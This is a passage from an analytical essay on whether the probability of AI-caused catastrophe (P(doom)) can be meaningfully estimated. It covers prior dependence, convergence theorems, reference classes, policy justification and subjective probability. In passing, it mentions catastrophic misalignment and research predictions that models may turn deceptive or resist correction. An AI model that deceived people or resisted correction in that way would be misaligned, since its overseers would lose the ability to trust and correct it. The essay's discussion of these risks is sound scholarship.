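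(p_H − p_L) × (2^(d−k) − 1) / (2^(d−k) + 1)

where p_H and p_L are the probabilities of catastrophe under H and L. Ann and Ben have d = 2, since odds of 4 to 1 amount to two bits, and with k = 0 the formula gives 89 × 3/5, or 53 points. If d is 10, the difference is almost the full 89 points. Ten bits is little more than a computer needs to store one typed letter.

Blee-Goldman says the essay is not nihilistic, because the length of the translator between two languages limits how much their probabilities can disagree. But this limit is very loose, because a 20-bit translator already allows nearly the whole range from 1% to 90%, and a translator between two rich languages would probably be much longer.

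Specialists broadly accept that the prior depends on the language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the choice of a universal machine, which amounts to a choice of language, as a widely recognised challenge for the theory. The ratio between the probabilities that two such priors assign to the same sequence can be "literally anything". *Realism about the external world* (2026) treats this as manageable, on the grounds that theorists in this field state probabilities only up to a constant factor and trust only results that hold for every universal machine, which Ann's 72% and Ben's 19% would not.

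*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all the languages produces the same class of priors as choosing one, so averaging only replaces the choice of language with a choice of weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine and add a translator for the language they prefer, which would make the hidden constants small. For P(doom), though, a shared machine would give people a common starting point by convention, but no new evidence about AI.

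### Does everyday evidence separate the frameworks?

The formula above requires k, which measures how well the evidence separates H from L, to be small. A commenter on the essay doubted this and gave the example of an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a meteor the size of the Moon heading for them. They have no past cases to count, but they know enough physics and geology to work out what will happen, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable.

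The commenter thought AI was similar, because people who argue about AI doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday life provides an enormous amount of evidence about all three. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience should therefore be able to settle the argument using existing information. It could even simulate a million civilisations, atom by atom, as they built superintelligence.

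Blee-Goldman replied that the meteor is unprecedented but its mechanism is familiar, whereas people disagree about how AI would cause or avoid a catastrophe. More data helps only if the two sides predict different observations. If both predict the same algorithms and the same politics today, the likelihood ratio is 1. The simulation would not help either, because even with unlimited computing power the reasoner would need to know which laws to simulate. Even a perfect prediction of every atom would not settle whether the result counted as doom.

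The reply is right about Bayes' theorem, but whether both sides make the same predictions about the present is an empirical question, and Blee-Goldman offers no measurement. The main support for the reply is that successful models are modular, so someone who expects a catastrophe could presumably adopt the best available model of present-day AI and add a prediction of catastrophe to it.

That argument would apply to the meteor too. One could hypothesize that physics works normally until the day of impact, when the meteor passes harmlessly through the planet. This hypothesis fits every observation so far as well as ordinary physics does, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. The inhabitants reject it because it is contrived, which is a judgement about priors. Even a canonical probability therefore depends on priors that reasonable people happen to share. Sterkenburg describes a common Bayesian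 view on which priors express assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Asteroids and AI differ in degree, but the difference is large, because almost nobody takes the harmless meteor seriously, while informed people do take both H and L seriously.

Weak evidence can also add up. A hundred independent findings, each 5% more likely under L than under H, together favour L by about 130 to 1. If everyday evidence is like this, the commenter is right. If the findings are not independent, or about half of them favour H, together they may provide almost no evidence either way.

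How much quiet years count as evidence depends on when the danger comes under H. Suppose H's 90% and L's 1% are each spread over thirty years at a constant annual rate, which for H is about 7.4%. Ten quiet years are then 2.1 times as likely under L as under H. If all the danger under H comes after superintelligence arrives, quiet years before then are no evidence at all. Blee-Goldman writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place, but that is true only for a framework that never specifies a date.

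Some writers distrust a quiet past for a different reason. Nobody would have survived to record an event that wiped out all life. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk. Screening would be a problem whether or not Thomas is right, because it could affect even distant astronomers watching the Earth, who would survive whatever happened here.

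### Agreement in the long run

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins seems to imply that priors eventually stop mattering. They proved that if two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, each should be certain that their predictions will converge. The ideal reasoners in Blee-Goldman's argument meet this condition. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) point out in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that any two universal priors of the standard kind differ by at most a constant factor, so neither gives zero probability to anything the other allows.

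The essay mentions a limiting case in which rational people never converge, citing *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* by the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. The paper's relevant result concerns people who rule out some of each other's possibilities. If only a share δ of a person's opinion is compatible with the other's in this sense, that person should expect full agreement with probability δ and complete polarisation with probability 1 − δ. For reasoners with universal priors, δ is 1, so permanent polarisation could not affect the ideal reasoners in the essay's mathematics. It could affect real people, who may dismiss each other's theories entirely.

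The convergence theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. If H and L predict the same observations until superintelligence arrives, Ann and Ben will agree only afterwards, when it may be too late to act. Agreement can be slow even with excellent data. In an example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two people start with probabilities of heads of 11% and 89%, then see the same coin flips. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some events in the infinite sequence of later flips still differ by 23 points.

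### One finding, opposite conclusions

The same evidence can also push people's estimates further apart. In Blee-Goldman's example, a company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers do not yet know about. Someone with Yudkowsky's framework raises P(doom) because they see capabilities growing faster than control, while someone with Bostrom's lowers it because they expect the warning to prompt governments to regulate AI in time. Blee-Goldman calls this differential screening, and again treats the two men's views as hypothetical examples.

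Nielsen and Stewart give the exact condition for this to happen. Each person has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable they think the finding is if the event will happen than if it will not. The lower probability falls and the higher one rises when the ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher one. In their example, two experts forecast an election in which each of two parties must first choose between two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. When they learn who won the primaries, the expert at 42% thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and drops to 33%, while the expert at 58% thinks it has picked its stronger one and rises to 67%, and neither has made a mistake.

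*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that Bayesians' beliefs can also diverge if they disagree about how biased a public source is. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians towards opposite extremes on every issue at once, though some stronger forms of divergence are impossible.

Differential screening is hard to reconcile with the example of Ann and Ben. If H and L are complete models, each fixes the probability of every finding, so a finding changes everyone's odds on H by the same factor. The essay's first proposition depends on this. A finding can move people's probabilities in opposite directions only for a broader claim, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe", which covers many detailed models that people weight differently.

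To estimate how long agreement would take, Blee-Goldman treats the gap between two people as a random walk. Suppose that each finding moves the gap by one step, and that a share q of findings widen it. If q is below one half, closing a gap of n steps takes on average

n / (1 − 2q) findings

Closing a gap of 20 steps takes 20 findings if none of them widen it, but on average 100 if 40% do and 1,000 if 49% do. The essay calls this growth "superexponential", but in this simple walk the average number of findings is inversely proportional to 1 − 2q, where q is the share of findings that widen the gap. If more than half do, the gap may never close. At 60%, the 20-step gap has about one chance in 3,300 of ever closing.

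Blee-Goldman concludes that agreement would take far longer than any period that matters for policy. That conclusion depends on q, which the essay does not estimate. The walk also treats people's readings of a finding as fixed, although those readings contain predictions that can fail. Someone who lowers P(doom) because zero-day exploits will lead to regulation has predicted regulation, and if none follows, that person's framework loses credibility. Blee-Goldman's remedy uses this possibility by having rivals agree beforehand on observable precursors and on what each one would mean.

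### A loss that nobody could confirm

The other half of the essay concerns the endpoint. The permanent loss of humanity's potential has the form

there is a time t such that, at every later time, humanity has not recovered

No finite observation can confirm or refute the claim that civilization will at some point collapse and never recover. A recovery might come after the observation ends, and a final collapse might follow any recovery. The same is true of claims about permanent disempowerment and permanent totalitarian rule.

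A forecaster could try to estimate the probability by simulating many futures on a computer and counting the share that end in doom. This requires a rule that classifies each simulated future as doom or not. The rule must give its answer after examining a finite stretch of the future, but the correct answer depends only on what happens in the endless remainder, so every such rule misclassifies some possible futures. Blee-Goldman proves a minimum error that depends on the rule's length, and argues that a rule that correctly classified all futures up to a given level of complexity would need information that no program can compute. People would have to supply that information from their own frameworks. They could accept a simple rule that misclassifies many futures, or a complicated one that depends heavily on whoever wrote it.

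However, an event that no algorithm can decide may still have an exact probability. The universal prior is likewise precisely defined, even though no program can compute it in general. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that computing it would mean adding up the weights of all the shortest inputs that make a universal machine produce a given output. The reasons no program can do this are closely related to the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

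A simple model gives an exact answer even about permanent loss. Suppose that after a collapse the chance of recovery is 1/2 in the first century, 1/4 in the second if recovery has not yet come, 1/8 in the third, and so on, and that any recovery lasts. The probability that recovery never comes is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 28.9%

If ten centuries passed without recovery, the probability that the loss was permanent would rise to 99.9%, though this would not be proof. Counting the loss as permanent after ten centuries would also give a very good estimate of that probability at the outset, 28.91% against a true value of 28.88%.

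The proven minimum error does not prevent this kind of approximation. It halves with each extra bit in the rule, so for a 1,000-bit rule it is around 1 in 10³⁰¹, apart from a constant factor. The actual error may be much larger, but for any given probability model and any desired accuracy, some rule that looks at a finite stretch of the future comes that close to the true probability.

But a rule that works well for one model can be badly wrong for another. If the chance of recovery is 1% in every century, recovery is eventually certain and the probability of permanent loss is zero, yet the ten-century rule would give 90%. Nobody has data on how often civilisations recover after thousands of years, so the choice between models rests on priors, and defining the endpoint runs into the same lack of evidence as estimating the probability.

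Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a similar contrast in the sunrise problem, which asks how probable it is that the sun will rise every day forever, given that it always has so far. Under a universal prior, this probability approaches 1 as the record of sunrises grows, although nobody could ever verify that the sun will rise forever. But a second observer, who also receives daily information from a black box, could for some streams of information become convinced that the sun will one day fail to rise, while considering it less and less likely that it will fail tomorrow. No computable random process has a positive chance of producing such a stream. Such streams are still mathematically possible, and they show that reasoners can agree about tomorrow while disagreeing completely about whether something will ever happen.

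A dated endpoint avoids the problem. Survivors could check whether more than 10% of people had died within five years of a stated day, and human extinction by a stated date is also decidable in principle. But setting a date does not settle how much weight Ann and Ben should give H. If H and L refer to such an endpoint, Ann and Ben still arrive at probabilities of 72% and 19%.

Another option is to define a catastrophe as a large drop in the expected value of the future, one of the definitions that the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Such a drop could happen on a particular day. But the definition would itself contain probabilities, and Greaves discusses what kind they should be. If they were credences, Ann and Ben might disagree about whether a catastrophe had already happened.

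### Proofs, assumptions and a conjecture

According to the essay's main text, the screening property "proves" that data cannot remove the influence of the priors for unprecedented risks. In the mathematical appendix, the same property is a definition, which a given problem may or may not satisfy. Several of the essay's other conclusions similarly depend on assumptions.

| Claim in the essay | Status |
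|---|---|
| Evidence changes the odds between two complete models by the same factor in every language | Proof |
| Two languages can give very different probabilities of catastrophe | Proof, on condition that the evidence barely separates the models and the languages favour opposite sides |
| Present evidence about AI barely separates the frameworks | Assumption |
| Real frameworks favour opposite sides by many bits | Assumption |
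| Disputed findings add up like a random walk | Assumption |
| Every rule that stops misclassifies some possible futures | Proof, on condition that the answer depends only on the endless remainder and that programs can generate futures of both kinds |
| Permanent loss is as hard to decide as any event of its logical form | Assumption |
| The best rules of limited length in two very different languages sort futures differently | Conjecture |

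The assumption about permanent loss requires that computations of unlimited length be possible in the future. Blee-Goldman supports it by noting that language models with added memory can probably perform any computation, but this is true only if the memory is unlimited. If "permanent" meant "for a million years", a finite record would be enough to determine whether a loss was permanent.

The conjecture is that people with different frameworks would count different futures as doom, even if each chose the best rule available to them. Blee-Goldman tried several ways of proving it, failed, and asked readers for help. If it is false, Ann and Ben might agree on a definition of doom despite their different languages but still disagree about its probability.

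## The view that the estimates lack the grounds policy requires

Even if forecasters agreed on a definition of doom, a government that acted on their estimates would have to justify those estimates to the people its policies would burden. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no government could do so at present. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they do not object to academics or companies forecasting extinction for their own purposes. They also allow that better evidence could one day make such forecasts fit for policy, though they do not expect it.

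The numbers have since spread well beyond specialists. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many strands to follow. He was writing after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), inside an AI company a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A government that multiplied such a figure by the size of the loss would be treating a statement of uncertainty as a measured probability.

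### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince someone who doubts a probability. The forecaster can count past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or offer a personal judgment.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which data they use, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI extinction, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

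Their example of deduction comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts, and that everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Physics lets astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power general intelligence would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they were right, the estimate would not help anyone work out whether people could control such a system.

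A theory's estimate of a risk also leaves out the chance that the theory is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's warning that this chance often dominates the overall estimate when a risk is improbable and severe. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but its user thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken. The user's final estimate will then depend almost entirely on how large the risk would be in that case, which can't be calculated from the model. So a forecaster who heeds Bostrom's warning must guess, even with a good model.

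The remaining possible basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate can still point to a record of good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament, where estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of 100 or more. They found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

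They don't think a good record on other questions helps much either. Few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year, for example, even from someone who had predicted many elections correctly. They also calculate that a habit of exaggerating very rare risks would be practically impossible to detect in a forecaster's record.

This test is demanding, because a forecast that fails to convince a determined sceptic might still be the best guide available, and a person making a private decision could reasonably use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on their further claim that governments need more than the best available guess.

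### Which past cases count

The difficulty of choosing past cases is known as the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects every reading of probability, not just the frequency reading. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) applies his argument to AI, saying that a person has to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before assigning it a probability. AI extinction could be a case of new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence.

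A simple rule shows how far apart the resulting numbers can be. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened s times in n cases, its probability in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The counts below are only illustrative.

| AI extinction as a case of | Past cases | How many ended humanity | Probability in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe for the species | 3,000 centuries of human existence | 0 | 0.03% |
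| A new technology going wrong | 20 transformative technologies | 0 | 4.5% |
| An unprecedented transition in intelligence | None | 0 | 50% |

The 50% reflects a complete lack of data. If we count the rise of *Homo sapiens* as an earlier transition, and as a fatal one because other human species died out, the rule gives 67%. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* recommends starting any estimate from zero, because the base rate of human extinction is zero. But the first two rows of the table both have a base rate of zero, and 3,000 safe centuries are much more reassuring than 20 safe technologies.

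Anyone who wants evidence to support a credence has to decide which past events are relevant, even if they don't use Laplace's rule or name a reference class. The Cosmos Institute concludes that there is no principled way to choose.

Taken alone, this argument would also count against car insurers' estimates, because a driver belongs to one class by age, another by city and another by type of car. But the choice of class changes the insurer's figure by perhaps 20%, whereas the largest probability in the table is about 1,500 times the smallest. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the problem as a matter of degree. They place political events in the middle of the range, and cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. Forecasters could compare that to a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and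 Tetlock thinks such comparisons are useful.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments already have to think about serious risks without a clear reference class. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton. Acton compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons, which has happened in only one war, to forecasting a modern US presidential election from those held before 1804. He still recommends making such forecasts, partly because doing so makes people ask how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. This is a good reason to make the forecasts, but it doesn't make them reliable.

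### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many people's estimates would cancel out the errors, because they suspect that most of the errors point the same way. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI can change the world, and that belief may also make it easy to imagine that AI will end badly. Within the AI safety community, a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. In most fields, experience would expose a shared bias. A few elections would reveal that a group of forecasters always favoured incumbents, for example, but forecasts of extinction can't be corrected this way.

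Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic scoring rule pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range, because a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. More exactly, they say in a note, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, although the median might be closer to what people mean by their true belief. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 3.4%.

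For expected loss, however, the average is the right number. That forecaster thinks the event has a 3.4% chance of happening, and using 0.1% would ignore the possibility that contributes nearly all the danger. The scoring rule does not bias the estimate for this purpose, but it makes the answer depend heavily on the least certain part of the forecaster's opinion.

The social pressures toward high estimates are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure them. People whose income depends on AI have the opposite motive, to play down its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that estimates could be too low, but find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They consider this fair because people who want restrictions are using high estimates to justify them, and so have to answer the charge of exaggeration.

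### What a state owes the people it restricts

This burden of proof comes from the liberal democratic principle that, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government owes people an explanation for a law because they can't ignore it, as they can ignore published odds on a horse race. The explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are large and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify would take a great deal from the companies and researchers who rely on them.

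Their later paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops this principle and repeats that AI risk estimates lack a basis in past cases or theory. It adds that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking the principle. Requiring a licence to build a model restricts people's freedom in a way that funding better defences does not, and a cost-benefit calculation can easily miss this difference. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds.

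*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, treats the principle as a matter of degree. A policy needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Kapoor and Narayanan consider US export controls on AI chips a modest intervention and a licensing system for new models a much more drastic one. The essay is mostly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, for which there is more evidence than for extinction.

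The principle can also be used against AI companies. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people, who could reasonably reject its belief that the risk is small. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In those industries, makers have to demonstrate that a product is safe before selling it. If the same rule should apply to AI, the lack of a reliable estimate counts against the developers.

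Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drug makers can run trials, so they know what they have to show. Nobody knows how to demonstrate that an AI model's extinction risk is below a given level, and a rule that required it might amount to a ban. That would be a serious drawback, but it doesn't explain why the people exposed to the risk, rather than those creating it, should bear the uncertainty.

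### A number that nothing can correct

The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, has a more basic objection. *Not Even Wrong* begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong. Likewise, if someone early in the COVID pandemic had put the fatality rate at 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would have revealed the error.

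A P(doom) of 30% is consistent with AI going well and with it going badly. The Cosmos Institute concludes that such a number describes the speaker's state of mind and gives no information about the world. It also objects to people who defend the number as a rough heuristic and then use it to calculate an expected loss. It thinks they should either stop doing the calculation or hold the number to the standards of a serious estimate.

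No single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain, just as none can refute a 30% chance of extinction. But people can check a forecaster's record over hundreds of rain forecasts, as the Cosmos Institute recognises. The objection therefore rests on the lack of a comparable record for extinction. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it does not show that they are uninformative. A doctor's first estimate of how deadly a new disease is may reflect real knowledge before anyone can check it.

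Some values of P(doom) are also easier to test than others, if they come with a date. If Carol gives a 99% chance of extinction by 2030 and Dan gives 1%, survival until then is 99 times as likely on Dan's view as on Carol's. But if Carol gives 30% and Dan gives 10%, survival is only about 1.3 times as likely on Dan's view. Survival would therefore be strong evidence against extreme pessimism, but it would do little to settle disagreements between people with moderate estimates, which could continue indefinitely.

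The Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to make narrower claims that could be proved wrong. They can predict that a certain kind of training will make models deceptive, that models above some level of capability will resist correction, or that bad behaviour learned on one task will spread to others. Experiments can test each of these predictions, but there is no tested model for turning the results into a probability of extinction, so two researchers can agree on the result of every experiment and still give very different values of P(doom). Epidemiologists had such a model for COVID. They used it to forecast deaths from hospital admissions, and could compare the forecasts with actual deaths.

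### Numbers and accountability

Hickman thinks people are more accountable when they give numbers. Everyone who gives advice about AI makes claims about the future, and it is hard to hold anyone to verbal claims because people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", without saying how small a negligible risk is.

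In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. If the attack happens, the second person will have made the better forecast, and anyone will be able to see this without waiting for a catastrophe.

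The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman does not mention this, but it helps the argument, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the first person had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would be worrying.

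A good forecast of the attack would still test only part of the second person's view, because it would not test the step from a cyberattack to a catastrophe, where the Cosmos Institute sees the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a record on such questions. But they warn that the questions have to describe something that matters. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity by exam results.

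Hickman also defends forecasts that change over time, using the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance. By late January they gave it 45%, and on 11 February the figure rose to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is one success, chosen after the event, on a question with a short deadline and troops visibly gathering at the border. The example shows that a group can make good use of incoming evidence about an unusual event, but forecasters of AI extinction have much less evidence of that kind.

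### The estimate inside a refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor ended their 2024 essay by rejecting restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not have to be helpful if it is high.

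*AI as Normal Technology* supplies the missing argument that restrictions cause harm. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, many services will depend on the same models and share their flaws, and fewer researchers will be able to study how to make them safe. These effects are plausible, but no set of past cases or tested theory shows that they outweigh the danger that restrictions would prevent, so the claim that restrictions do more harm than good fails the test that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to P(doom). Englander's comment is a weaker objection to the principle about freedom, because a restriction can be unjustified without being harmful.

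A related objection is that a government cannot avoid estimating the risk, because whatever it does implies an estimate. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 per person and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, the value Jones used, the policy is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

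However, a government's refusal to adopt a policy doesn't always reveal how probable it thinks the risk is. The government might think the policy illegitimate whatever the risk, or doubt that it would work. Judging whether a policy would work also means judging likelihoods, which is difficult. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter, noted that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want products that do what they are told. This makes it hard to tell what would happen without any effort at safety, and therefore how much a policy adds.

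Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do not depend on the estimate. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to classing risks this way and then giving them lower priority. Calling a risk speculative does not by itself justify delay, because a government may have to decide before the research is finished.

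Many policies avoid the problem. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and research on AI risks would be useful under almost any estimate, although a government would still have to decide how much to spend on them. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes policies, including the open release of models, that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, cautiously and for now. A policymaker would probably accept that advice if they put the chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence arriving soon at one in a million, but reject it if they put the chance at one in two.

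## The view that a probability can always be given

A policymaker deciding whether to follow that advice has to judge how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is. Some defenders of the expected-loss argument say every choice under uncertainty involves such a judgment, because anyone who chooses consistently acts on a probability, even if they never state it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this view between the 1920s and the 1950s. Pawitan and Lee (2021) write in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability. Donald Trump's re-election and human extinction from AI would then both have probabilities in the same sense as heads on a fair coin.

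### From choices to credences

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, judged snow in Chicago in May 1994 less probable than a Republican victory in the 1996 presidential election, but more probable than Adolf Hitler still being alive. He knew that many people thought such statements meant "precisely nothing", and he gave them a meaning by linking them to choices. In his example, a man is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

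A comparison with known odds turns this ranking into a number. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red. If the man has no preference between betting his dollar on the brown egg and betting it on drawing a red ball, his credence that the egg is good is 70%. Savage reached numbers by adding another postulate, but Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann built known odds into the theory. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains, each act in their version gives the person a lottery ticket with known odds, and events determine which ticket the person gets.

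Savage's postulates are rules for consistent preferences. One expresses what he called the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats were, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. As Gaifman and Liu (2017) summarise in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy such rules, those preferences determine a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every consequence, and the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

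The theorem assumes that the person can rank any two acts. Savage considered dropping this assumption, since people often feel unable to decide, but he guessed that the theory would lose much of its power and become little more realistic. Someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development is better than no pause violates only this assumption. Critics who prefer ranges of probability to single numbers reject it.

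### Why the numbers have to add up

Ramsey and de Finetti argued that a person whose credences break the rules of probability would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening. They should be willing to pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10, and exactly one will pay, so the buyer is certain to lose $0.10.

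Credences that add up to less than 100% also guarantee a loss. If the person gives the two outcomes 30% and 60%, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from them for $0.90 and collect $1 whichever outcome occurs. The person can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the prices add up to exactly $1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that someone can make a Dutch book against any set of betting prices that violates the axioms of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms, at least if the number of bets is finite. De Finetti called credences coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

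People can refuse to bet, and an incoherent person might meet an incompetent bookmaker who takes the wrong side and gives them a certain profit. The argument is more convincing if the loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti understood it. The person in the example values the two tickets at $1.10 together, even though they are worth exactly $1 because one of them must pay. Savage defended his own rules similarly. He admitted that he couldn't refute someone who preferred to break them, but when he noticed that he preferred one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs.

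### Bets on extinction

Extinction is awkward to bet on. A ticket that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless however likely extinction is, because its owner will not be alive to collect. The opposite ticket, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is worth almost $1 to anyone who pays for it only after the deadline, because they will never pay if humanity dies. The two prices add up to $1 and are coherent, but someone who puts the risk at 90% would offer the same prices as someone who puts it at 1%.

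The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* similarly concludes that the betting interpretation of probability is incomplete, because a bet cannot elicit a person's probability for an event that nobody could verify. Savage avoided the problem with the eggs by promising to replace them, but no one can make that promise in a bet on human extinction.

A comparison with a lottery can still work if extinction is the bad outcome on both sides. The person being asked chooses between two worlds. In one, AI develops as it otherwise would. In the other, AI is harmless, but a random device has a known chance r of wiping out humanity by the same date. If r is tiny, a person who fears AI will choose the device, and if r is close to 100% they will choose AI. Their credence in extinction from AI is the value of r at which they are indifferent. It doesn't matter how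 bad they think extinction is, because it is equally bad in both worlds. The good outcomes must match too, so someone who expects AI to cure cancer has to imagine the same cure in the world with the device.

This choice is imaginary, so nobody can check the answer against what the person would really do. Savage distrusted asking people directly how probable they found something, but he thought asking what they would do was the right method for people who want to check their own decisions for consistency. The method is less useful to a government deciding whether to believe someone else's number, because that person risks nothing by making an imaginary choice.

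People can also bet real money if the pessimist collects in advance. *Betting on bad futures* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether the world will end within a year. Alice, who thinks it will, takes Bob's money now and enjoys it. If the world survives, she returns the money with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

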